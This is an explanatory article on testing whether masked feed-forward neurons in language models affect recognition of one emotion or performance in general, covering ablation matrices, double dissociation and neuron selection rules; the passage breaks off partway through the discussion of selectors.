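# Testing whether neuron masks in language models affect one emotion or performance in general

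## Neurons, masks and emotion categories

Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, can often classify a message as angry or sad. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to find out which parts of the network this ability depends on. They pick out a small set of internal units that respond more to one emotion, such as anger, than to others, switch those units off, and check whether the model gets worse at recognizing anger but not sadness or fear. These experiments test how a model processes emotional material and give no evidence on whether it feels anything.

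### The feed-forward layer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words (in multimodal models also slices of sound or image), and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

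$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the token's vector after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since each block contributes by addition, one can ask what a single piece of a block contributed.

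The pieces of a feed-forward block are its neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrote the block's output as a plain sum over them:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector, which is the same for every input once the model is trained. $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which the layer computes for each token from the token's current vector $x$. So a neuron can change the residual stream only along one line, and its activation sets the size of the change. GPT-2, a small early model, has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, about 37,000 in all. Geva and colleagues had graduate students inspect the words that a sample of output vectors make more likely, and many of the vectors favoured a recognisable group of words. One in GPT-2 promotes "drinks",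 "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

That was an older design, in which a single dot product decides the activation. Most current models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that have it, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. In the gated version the activation is a product of two numbers:

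$$m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)$$

Training determines both $g_i$ and $u_i$. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first factor is the gate. When it is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second factor is. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron with an open gate can either add or subtract a multiple of its output vector.

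Papers differ in which number they record for each neuron. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, record the product of the gate and the value it multiplies. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, record only the gate and count a neuron as active when its gate is positive. The choice makes no difference when switching a neuron off, because a gate of zero makes the product zero. It can matter when assigning a neuron to an emotion, since the gate might be positive equally often for two emotions while the product has opposite signs.

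### A layer with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the residual stream has two coordinates, the first favouring the answer "anger" and the second "sadness". A token arrives with the vector (1, 1). The neurons' activations are 3, 1 and 2, and their output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The layer then adds 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

| Intervention | Layer adds | Residual stream afterwards | Favoured answer |
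|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | (6, 4) | anger, by 2 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | (2, 3) | (3, 4) | sadness, by 1 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | (5, 2) | (6, 3) | anger, by 3 |
| Neuron 3 set to zero | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | anger, by 2 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes (3, 0) and flips the answer. Zeroing neuron 3 removes (2, 2) but does not change the answer, because that neuron contributes equally to both emotions. On another text, neuron 1 might already have an activation of zero, in which case zeroing it would remove nothing.

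In a real model, masking a neuron also changes the activations of unmasked neurons in later layers, because those layers compute from the altered stream. These changes may compensate for the loss or spread it. A single neuron may also serve several functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, treats a neuron as straightforward to interpret if it responds to a single concept. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs instead, a property known as polysemanticity. According to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), this led much of the field to switch from single neurons to learned combinations of them.

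Later work has restored some confidence in neurons as a unit of study. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. When they left about 200 neurons working normally and held all the others at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb form. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or clearly dominant function, though some are polysemantic. These findings make it defensible to experiment on neurons, but "anger neuron" is still not a safe label, because switching a neuron off removes all of its functions.

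### Masks, ablation and steering

A mask is a set of neurons that an experimenter changes while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To build a mask for anger, researchers run the model on examples of each emotion, record the activations, score every neuron by how selectively it responds to anger, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues keep 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in the part of the model that produces its answers. They then test the mask on clips they didn't use to select the neurons.

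Ablation replaces the activations of the masked neurons with another value, usually zero and sometimes an average, while the model runs. It doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the mask restores the original model. Steering strengthens the masked neurons instead. Zhao and colleagues multiply their gates by 1 + α, so α = 0.5 increases each contribution by 50% and would raise neuron 1 in the toy layer from 3 to 4.5. Multiplying has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, use a method that does work on such neurons, adding a share of the neuron's average activation on examples of the target emotion.

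Ablation shows whether the model's performance depends on the masked neurons, and steering shows whether increasing their activity is enough to change the outcome. Steering can work with very few neurons. Geva and colleagues strengthened ten neurons in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

### The recognition task and the six emotions

The usual test is a multiple-choice question. The model receives a text, a voice clip or a picture of a face with a list of emotions, and must choose one. In their speech experiments, Zhao and colleagues prompt the model to listen to a clip, choose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options and reply with only the number. They shuffle the options for every clip so that a tendency to answer "3" cannot favour any one emotion.

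The score is accuracy, the share of examples on which the model's answer matches the dataset's label. Guessing among five options gives 20%, and models do not always score far above that. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured three multimodal models before masking and found accuracies of 49 to 64% on faces but only 27 to 37% on speech.

Most studies of text use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, which are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Studies of voices and faces are limited to the labels that come with their recordings. The face experiments cover anger, fear, happiness, sadness and "neutral", and one of the speech collections includes frustration. Any such list is a simplification, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* that it leaves out jealousy, embarrassment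 and relief. Some categories are also closer together than others. When Wang and colleagues plotted a model's internal vectors while it produced text in each of the six emotions, anger landed close to disgust, and sadness close to fear. A mask for anger that also hurts performance on disgust has therefore not clearly failed. "Neutral" differs from the other categories because a model may arrive at it by finding no sign of any of them.

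Recognising an emotion is a different task from expressing one. A model recognises anger by reading an angry message and outputting a label, but to express anger it has to write or speak angrily itself, perhaps about an event that the prompt doesn't call infuriating. To study expression, Wang and colleagues wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without openly emotional words such as "happy" and "sad", and instructed the model to respond with a given emotion. They argue that earlier work looked only at recognition and so could not explain how a model generates emotional text. The two abilities may share neurons, but evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other. A neuron that only makes the label "anger" more likely could strongly affect the results of a labelling test and barely affect an angry reply.

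### From the sentiment neuron to emotion neurons

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They fitted a simple classifier to its 4,096 internal units and noticed that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy on a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096. Fixing its value at the positive or negative end made the network write matching reviews, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the unit contained almost all of the sentiment signal.

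Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron by deleting it from the classifier's inputs and retraining. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on a set of shorter reviews rose slightly. Classifiers with 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the one that had only the sentiment neuron. So a unit can predict sentiment very well without being necessary for detecting it. This deletion is a weaker intervention than more recent ablations, because the network still ran with the unit in place and the retrained classifier could learn to rely on other units. They also found that adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%.

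In 2025, Lee and colleagues went beyond the coarse distinction between positive and negative emotion and looked for a separate set of neurons for each of Ekman's six emotions in two Llama models. Other groups did similar work in 2026 on speech, faces and, in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, several languages at once.

### Four explanations for a fall in accuracy

Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 angry texts, and only 60 after researchers mask its "anger neurons". The mask may have removed something the model uses to process anger, but at least three other explanations also fit this drop.

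A mask that lowers accuracy on one emotion may have damaged the model in general. Some neurons matter for almost everything, such as following the instruction or producing a valid answer, and masking them lowers accuracy on every emotion. Zhao and colleagues found this when they masked the neurons that fire most often. In the model Audio Flamingo 3, these masks cut accuracy by 34.62 points on the emotion used to choose the neurons and by 35.30 points on the others.

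A second possibility is that the mask makes the model answer "anger" less often, whatever text it reads. The model would then miss more angry texts but mistake fewer sad texts for angry ones. Accuracy on sadness might even rise, and the mask's effect would look specific to anger. Yet the model may still distinguish angry from sad texts internally as well as before. Shuffling the options does not rule this out, because the bias is against the word "anger", not its number in the list.

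Alternatively, the neurons may respond to words or topics that happen to accompany anger in the examples, such as "furious", "unacceptable" or complaints about a late delivery. Lee and colleagues used dialogues that another model had written under instructions to convey one emotion vividly, and such dialogues may well have a distinctive vocabulary. A mask that removed the response to that vocabulary would reduce performance on anger but not sadness, just as a mask that removed anger processing would. Comparing emotions exposes general damage but cannot show whether the neurons respond to anger or to the wording that accompanies it. That requires examples in which the emotion appears without its usual wording, which is why Wang and colleagues kept emotion words out of their event descriptions.

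A 20-point fall in accuracy may have several of these causes at once. Results in which accuracy does not fall are no easier to interpret. When Lee and colleagues masked the anger neurons of the smaller Llama model, its accuracy on anger rose slightly. Zheng and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had selected in a model of the same size, and accuracy rose for five of the six emotions. Other neurons may have compensated for the masked ones, or the selection may have picked neurons that fire for an emotion without contributing to the answer.

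## The matrix of masks and emotions, and how to read it

Testing a mask on several emotions shows whether it damages performance in general. One mask is not enough, though, because some emotions may be easier to disrupt than others, no matter which neurons the experimenter removes. Researchers therefore select one mask per emotion, test the model with each mask on examples of every emotion, and record the changes in accuracy in a square table. Zhao and colleagues report their speech and face experiments this way.

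### Self-effect, cross-effect and gap

Let $A_e$ be the model's accuracy on evaluation emotion $e$ without a mask, and $A_{s,e}$ its accuracy on the same examples with the mask for source emotion $s$. Each cell of the matrix holds the difference in percentage points:

$$D_{s,e} = A_{s,e} - A_e$$

Rows stand for source emotions and columns for evaluation emotions. The cells on the diagonal, $D_{s,s}$, are the self-effects, and all the other cells are cross-effects. With $K$ emotions, the self-cross gap of a mask is its self-effect minus the average of its $K-1$ cross-effects:

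$$G_s = D_{s,s} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{e \neq s} D_{s,e}$$

Suppose the anger mask lowers accuracy on anger from 80% to 66%, lowers accuracy on fear from 70% to 69% and raises accuracy on joy from 85% to 86%. The self-effect is −14 percentage points. The cross-effects are −1 and +1, which average 0, so the gap is −14 − 0 = −14. In an ablation experiment, a negative gap means that the mask reduced accuracy more on its own emotion than on the others, on average. In a steering experiment, the gap is expected to be positive.

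### What different matrices look like

The numbers in this table are invented. Each block of three rows is one complete matrix.

| Pattern | Mask | On anger | On fear | On joy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | anger | −14 | −1 | +1 | −14 |
| | fear | 0 | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| | joy | +1 | −1 | −14 | −14 |
| Generic | anger | −12 | −11 | −13 | 0 |
| | fear | −13 | −12 | −11 | 0 |
| | joy | −11 | −13 | −12 | 0 |
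| Shared by negative emotions | anger | −12 | −10 | 0 | −7 |
| | fear | −10 | −12 | 0 | −7 |
| | joy | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Researchers hope for the specific matrix. It rules out general damage, but a mask may still have made the model less sensitive to typical wording or less likely to give a particular answer.

In the generic matrix the self-effects are almost as large, so a study that tested each mask only on its own emotion would find three masks that seem to work. The gaps of zero show that each mask affects the other emotions just as much. But a mask that does nothing also has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the self-effect. Masking frequently firing neurons lowered Audio Flamingo 3's performance by about 35 points on every emotion, with a gap of only +0.68.

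The gap is also misleading when anger and fear share neurons. The anger mask has an effect of −10 on fear and 0 on joy, so its average cross-effect of −5 describes neither. Its gap of −7 looks like weak specificity to anger, but the mask strongly affects both anger and fear and has no effect on joy. The masked neurons might respond to something anger and fear have in common, such as unpleasantness, or the selector might have put many of the same neurons into both masks.

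Masks can also fail to lower accuracy anywhere, or raise it:

| Pattern | Mask | On anger | On fear | On joy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | anger | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| | fear | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| | joy | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | anger | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| | fear | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| | joy | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

An improvement on the diagonal is a specific effect with an unexpected sign. The neurons influence answers about their emotion, but on balance they push the model towards wrong ones. For example, zeroing neuron 2 in the toy layer widened the lead of "anger".

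Accuracy can also improve off the diagonal, which makes the gap larger. A gap of −12 can come from a self-effect of −6 with cross-effects of +6, or from a self-effect of −12 with cross-effects of zero. In the first case, half of the gap comes from better performance on other emotions, perhaps only because the model has stopped giving the masked emotion as a wrong answer. The face experiments show a small effect of this kind. Zhao and colleagues found that masking lowered Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on the masks' own emotions by 25.80 points and raised it on the others by 2.53, a gap of −28.33.

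### One fragile emotion

Now suppose that the model recognises fear only by a small margin. It usually picks the right answer, but almost any disturbance makes it pick another. The three masks have nothing to do with fear in particular, and each of them costs 20 points on fear and 2 points on everything else:

| Mask | On anger | On fear | On joy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | −2 | −20 | −2 | +9 |
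| fear | −2 | −20 | −2 | −18 |
| joy | −2 | −20 | −2 | +9 |

The fear mask lowers performance by 20 points on fear and 2 points on the other emotions, a gap of −18. The anger and joy masks hurt fear just as much, so this gap is not evidence that the neurons in the fear mask are specific to fear. Readers of a paper that reported only the fear mask couldn't see this, and the result would look impressive because the gap is wider than any in the specific matrix. The anger and joy masks each have a gap of −2 − (−11) = +9, so the average gap over all three masks is zero.

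The gaps sum to zero when each cell depends only on its column. The fear value then enters the sum once as a self-effect and twice, with a weight of minus one half, in the cross-effects of the other masks. These contributions cancel, as do those for anger and joy. Differences in fragility between emotions therefore don't distort the average gap over the full matrix, but they can distort the gap of a single mask. Anyone who claims to have found fear neurons needs to show the whole fear column, where the fear mask should do clearly more damage than the other masks.

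A standard correction removes both kinds of background at once. It subtracts from each cell the mean of its row, which measures how harmful the mask is overall, and the mean of its column, which measures how fragile the emotion is. It then adds back the mean of the whole matrix, which the two subtractions have removed twice:

$$\tilde{D}_{s,e} = D_{s,e} - \bar{D}_{s\cdot} - \bar{D}_{\cdot e} + \bar{D}$$

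In the fragile matrix, every row mean is −8, the column means are −2, −20 and −2, and the grand mean is −8. The corrected value for the fear mask on fear is −20 + 8 + 20 − 8 = 0, and the other eight cells also become 0. The specific matrix keeps its diagonal pattern, with values of roughly −9 on the diagonal and +5 elsewhere. A positive corrected value means that the mask did less harm than expected from its row and column, not that accuracy rose.

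The correction assumes that a mask's harmfulness and an emotion's fragility add up, but they may multiply instead. If the fear mask is twice as disruptive as the others, and fear is five times as fragile as the other emotions, the fear column might read −10, −20, −10 and the other columns −2, −4, −2. Nothing in this matrix is specific to fear, but the corrected value for the fear mask on fear is still −3.6. The anger column reveals the problem, because the fear mask does more damage to anger (−4) than the anger mask does (−2). Low initial accuracy can also distort the comparison, because an emotion that the model recognises 25% of the time cannot lose 30 points, however important the masked neurons are.

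### The language matrix behind the emotion studies

The emotion experiments follow a design that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used to study how models handle different languages. Zhao and colleagues cite it among the models for their procedure. Tang and colleagues selected a set of neurons for each language, set their activations to zero, and measured how well the model then worked in every language. In one experiment LLaMA-2 70B answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Subtracting the ratings without a mask from the ratings with one gives this matrix:

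| Mask | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
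| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

All six masks succeed if we compare them within each column, since every language's rating falls most under its own mask. Half of them seem to miss their target if we compare languages along each row. The Vietnamese mask lowers the French and Spanish ratings slightly more than the Vietnamese one, the Spanish mask lowers French most, and the Japanese mask lowers Chinese most. French is fragile in this test and loses 1.09 points on average across the masks. Japanese loses 0.36, partly because its unmasked rating of 2.86 is already close to the bottom of the scale.

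After the row and column correction, the Vietnamese mask has an effect of −0.55 on Vietnamese, −0.17 on Spanish and +0.01 on French, so the apparent damage to French was almost entirely background. Two pairs of languages still show the shared pattern, in which each language's mask affects the other language. The corrected values are −0.24 and −0.28 for Chinese and Japanese, and −0.23 and −0.36 for French and Spanish. About a quarter of the neurons selected for Chinese and Japanese belonged to both sets, which Tang and colleagues attribute to characters shared by the two writing systems. A random mask changed the ratings by between −0.17 and +0.26, so corrected values of this size deserve some caution.

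Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied the design to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and tested six models on each of the other 45 tasks, giving 2,070 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they were in different domains. Disabling a domain's neurons mainly hurt tasks in that domain, and disabling other domains' neurons hurt those tasks less. The models' initial accuracy was similar in every domain, between 81% and 85%, so it had about as much room to fall in each.

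Whether a mask's effect counts as specific depends on the other columns in the matrix. Han and colleagues' matrix includes columns for social reasoning, arithmetic and grammar, and three of the social reasoning tasks require the model to identify which emotion a person in a story would feel. A mask that damaged all emotions equally would therefore look specific to social reasoning in that matrix, but generic in a matrix of anger, fear and joy.

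### Single and double dissociation

The reasoning behind these matrices comes from the study of people with brain injuries. Each patient corresponds to a row and each psychological test to a column. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when a patient fails one test but passes another, and a double dissociation when a second patient shows the reverse. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who argued in 1955 that a single dissociation is weak evidence. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination but spares touch, both abilities may still depend on the temporal lobes, with vision being more easily impaired.

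Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more strain on it. The fear column in the fragile matrix is a similar case.

The second dissociation can count against a theory that fits the first, as two patients with impaired memory show. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. After a head injury, the patient KF could repeat only the first of two spoken digits, yet learned new material normally. HM's case fitted the 1960s theory that information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, but KF's case did not, and it shifted opinion towards a second route into long-term memory.

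Even opposite patterns in two patients can mislead if we compare each patient's scores only with that patient's other scores. Davies reports an argument by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice about two tasks that use the same system. Performance on the first task withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A mildly injured patient will then be better at the first task and a severely injured patient better at the second, even though the same system is damaged in both. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients on each task and require that patient A do better than patient B on one, and B better than A on the other.

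For masks, this means comparing cells within columns as well as within rows. Anger and fear show a double dissociation with crossover if

$$D_{a,a} < D_{f,a} \quad \text{and} \quad D_{f,f} < D_{a,f}$$

where $a$ stands for anger and $f$ for fear. The specific matrix passes, since −14 is less than 0 on anger and −14 is less than −1 on fear. The fragile matrix fails because the two masks have equal effects in each column. The matrix with an unusually disruptive fear mask fails too. In the language matrix every pair passes.

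Shallice's argument holds only if damage never improves performance, but masking a language model's neurons sometimes raises accuracy. One mask might shift answers from "anger" to "fear" and another from "fear" to "anger". This would produce a crossover even though the masks had changed only the model's preference between the two labels. Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stricter pattern called reversed association, in which performance on two tasks moves together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. For example, enlarging the anger mask might lower accuracy on both anger and fear, while replacing it with the fear mask raises one and lowers the other. They consider this pattern enough to infer at least two underlying processes, but those might still be general competence and a preference for certain labels.

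In some respects, masks are better evidence than brain injuries. Neuropsychologists have to assume that all healthy people share the same mental architecture, and that an injury removes parts of it without adding new ones. But all the masks in a matrix act on the same model, and the experimenter knows exactly which neurons each mask removes.

### Double dissociations without modules

In 1995 David Plaut used an artificial network that read words to challenge the inference that a double dissociation implies separate modules. As Bullinaria describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network turned letters into a pattern of semantic features through a layer of hidden units, and a loop of "clean-up" units then corrected errors in that pattern. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the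 clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Patients show the same contrast. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while patient PW read 13% and 67%.

Plaut's network had no module for either concrete or abstract words, because both kinds used both sets of connections. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the difference arose because concrete words had more semantic features. They made better use of the loop and depended less on the direct path from the letters.

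Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network without hidden units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. By the usual standard this is a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. The standard is lenient, because one copy with each pattern among 100 damaged copies is enough to meet it. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* says that when a network has a single mechanism, such findings come from the two tails of a bell curve. The same could happen in a large matrix if researchers picked out the most striking cells. This is less of a concern when they choose the masks in advance and report every cell.

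Bullinaria replies that the dispute over Plaut's network is partly about terminology, because the two damaged locations did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not one calls them modules. He also warns that small networks produce misleading dissociations, since a single unit can contribute so much to the output that it acts as a module by itself. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had ten units each. In Bullinaria's simulations with Nick Chater, such double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. This warning applies less to LLaMA-2 70B, which has about 2.29 million neurons.

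Davies concedes that a double dissociation never proves that separate modules exist. He treats it as part of an inference to the best explanation, in which evidence raises or lowers the support for competing theories. In his example, one patient has a blind spot at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 15 degrees. This is a double dissociation, but the visual field is continuous and has no module for either position. Anger and joy might likewise occupy different regions of one continuous space inside a model. A specific matrix would then show that the model relies on different neurons for the two emotions, but not that it has a separate mechanism for each.

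A generic matrix does not show that a model fails to separate emotions. Suppose one neuron carries the sum of the evidence for anger and fear, $a + f$, and another carries the difference, $a - f$. Zeroing either neuron damages both emotions. But the two neurons add up to $2a$ and differ by $2f$, so an experimenter could delete the evidence for anger alone by removing the component in which they rise and fall together.

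Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found such hidden separation in small recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks in one type of network, ablating neurons gave a double dissociation index of 0.00, while ablating combinations of neurons gave 0.37 or 0.47, depending on which combinations they allowed. They also report similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models, but they based this on which sentences lay close together, not on ablation. So if a neuron mask fails to isolate one emotion, the model may still represent emotions separately in some other form.

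### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often read ablation as a test of whether neurons are necessary and steering as a test of whether they are sufficient. Under the strict definitions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

By this standard, few emotion masks show necessity. The better masks in the speech experiments lowered accuracy on their own emotion by 11 to 15 points, so the models still recognised many of the clips. A safer claim is that the neurons contribute to recognition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation result holds for the edit and prompts used in the experiment, and does not show that the ablated components are the only ones responsible.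 Another set of neurons might produce a very similar matrix.

The inference can also fail because other components take over when a circuit loses one of its parts, which is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups by measuring how much harm removing each component does, first with the original circuit intact and then with that circuit already removed. Components whose removal does much more harm in the second case are likely backups. The paper tests the method on eight models besides GPT-2, and in all eight, adding these components to the circuit worked better than adding the same number of randomly chosen ones.

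Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that both ablation and steering can create activations the model would not normally have. A fall in accuracy may then be partly due to later layers receiving unfamiliar input. The book recommends testing such interventions on many prompts and comparing them with controls.

Steering shows sufficiency only in a weak sense, because it strengthens the chosen neurons while the rest of the network processes a voice or text that may already contain some anger. A more demanding test is to run the model on a neutral text, replace the activations of the masked neurons with the values they had on an angry text, and check whether the model now answers "anger". This keeps each neuron within its normal range, although the combination with the neutral text may still be unusual.

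Even a successful test may not show how the model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an example that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. They copied activations along a direction with two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The copying passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. Similarly, steering a set of "anger neurons" might reliably produce the answer "anger" even if those neurons play no part when the model recognises anger without steering.

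## How the neurons are selected

Whether an anger mask produces a specific or a generic matrix depends heavily on its selector, the rule that scores every neuron and decides which ones go into the mask. Zhao and colleagues compare four selectors that start from how often a neuron fires, while Wang and colleagues use one that starts from what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The formulas are short enough that we can work out in advance which neurons each selector will favour and what removing them should do.

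### Four rules based on firing

For every neuron and each emotion, the experimenter counts the tokens on which the neuron is active, which for Zhao and colleagues means that its gate is positive. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the neuron's firing probability for emotion $e$:

$$P_e = \frac{\text{tokens of emotion } e \text{ on which the neuron is active}}{\text{all tokens of emotion } e}$$

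With $K$ emotions, each neuron has a profile of $K$ probabilities. The simplest selector, LAP, ranks neurons by $P_e$ and keeps the highest. LAP stands for "language activation probability", a name from Tang and colleagues' work on languages. Their version instead accepted any neuron that fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens.

LAPE, which adds "entropy" to the name, measures how unevenly a neuron divides its firing among the emotions. It first rescales the profile so that it sums to one, then computes the entropy:

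$$\tilde{P}_e = \frac{P_e}{\sum_{e'} P_{e'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_e \tilde{P}_e \log \tilde{P}_e$$

A neuron's entropy is zero when it fires for only one emotion and highest when it fires equally often for all of them. LAPE therefore keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy. Each neuron gets a single score rather than one per emotion, so the experimenter needs another rule to assign it to an emotion.

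MAD, the mean activation difference, compares a neuron's firing probability for one emotion with its average $\bar{P}$ over all emotions:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_e = |P_e - \bar{P}|$$

ConAct, the contrastive activation margin, takes the emotion for which the neuron fires most and subtracts the firing probability of the runner-up:

$$\mathrm{ConAct}_e = P_{\text{highest}} - P_{\text{second}}$$

Only the top emotion receives this score. For every other emotion the neuron scores zero, so it can't realistically enter two masks.

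### Scoring four invented neurons

The first four columns of numbers below are firing probabilities. The LAP, MAD and ConAct columns give the scores for anger. Entropy is in base 2, so its maximum for four emotions is 2. The choice of base does not affect the ranking.

| Neuron | Anger | Fear | Joy | Surprise | LAP | LAPE (low is selective) | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
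| Rare | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Shared | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Anger-only | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

For anger, LAP ranks the constant neuron first and does not distinguish the shared neuron from the anger-only one. It also ranks the constant neuron first for fear, joy and surprise. In a real model, the four LAP masks would then contain nearly the same neurons, and the rows of the matrix would be nearly identical. Removing these neurons is likely to disturb everything the model does, because later layers receive their output on almost every token. The result would be the generic pattern, with gaps close to zero. The amount of damage depends on how much these neurons contribute, which a firing count does not measure, and in one of Zhao and colleagues' three models the LAP masks had almost no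 effect.

LAPE favors neurons that rarely fire, because rescaling the profile discards the overall rate. A neuron that fires on 0.2% of angry tokens and nowhere else looks more selective than one that fires on 60% of them and occasionally elsewhere. Rare neurons can also look selective by chance. A neuron that fires only once in the whole dataset always has an entropy of zero. If there are five emotions with equal numbers of tokens, a neuron that fires three times and has nothing to do with emotion still has a 1 in 25 chance of firing on the same emotion every time. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons could have enough of these to fill much of a mask. Removing them would change very little, so the matrix would probably show no effect anywhere.

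MAD and ConAct both rank the anger-only neuron highest. Both have a built-in minimum firing rate because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed the larger one, so the rare neuron can never score above 0.002. MAD gives the shared neuron a fairly high score for anger, while ConAct gives it almost nothing because it fires almost as often for fear. A MAD mask for anger should therefore do some damage to fear, more than a ConAct mask would.

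MAD also can't distinguish a neuron that fires for anger from one that stops firing for anger, because it takes an absolute value. The shared neuron fires much less than usual on joyful texts, so its score for joy is |0.10 − 0.35| = 0.25, the same as for anger. In general, a neuron that fires with probability $p$ for one emotion and never for the others has a score of $p - p/K = p(K-1)/K$ for that emotion. A neuron that fires with probability $p$ for every emotion except that one gets the same score, because its average is $p(K-1)/K$ and it never fires for that emotion.

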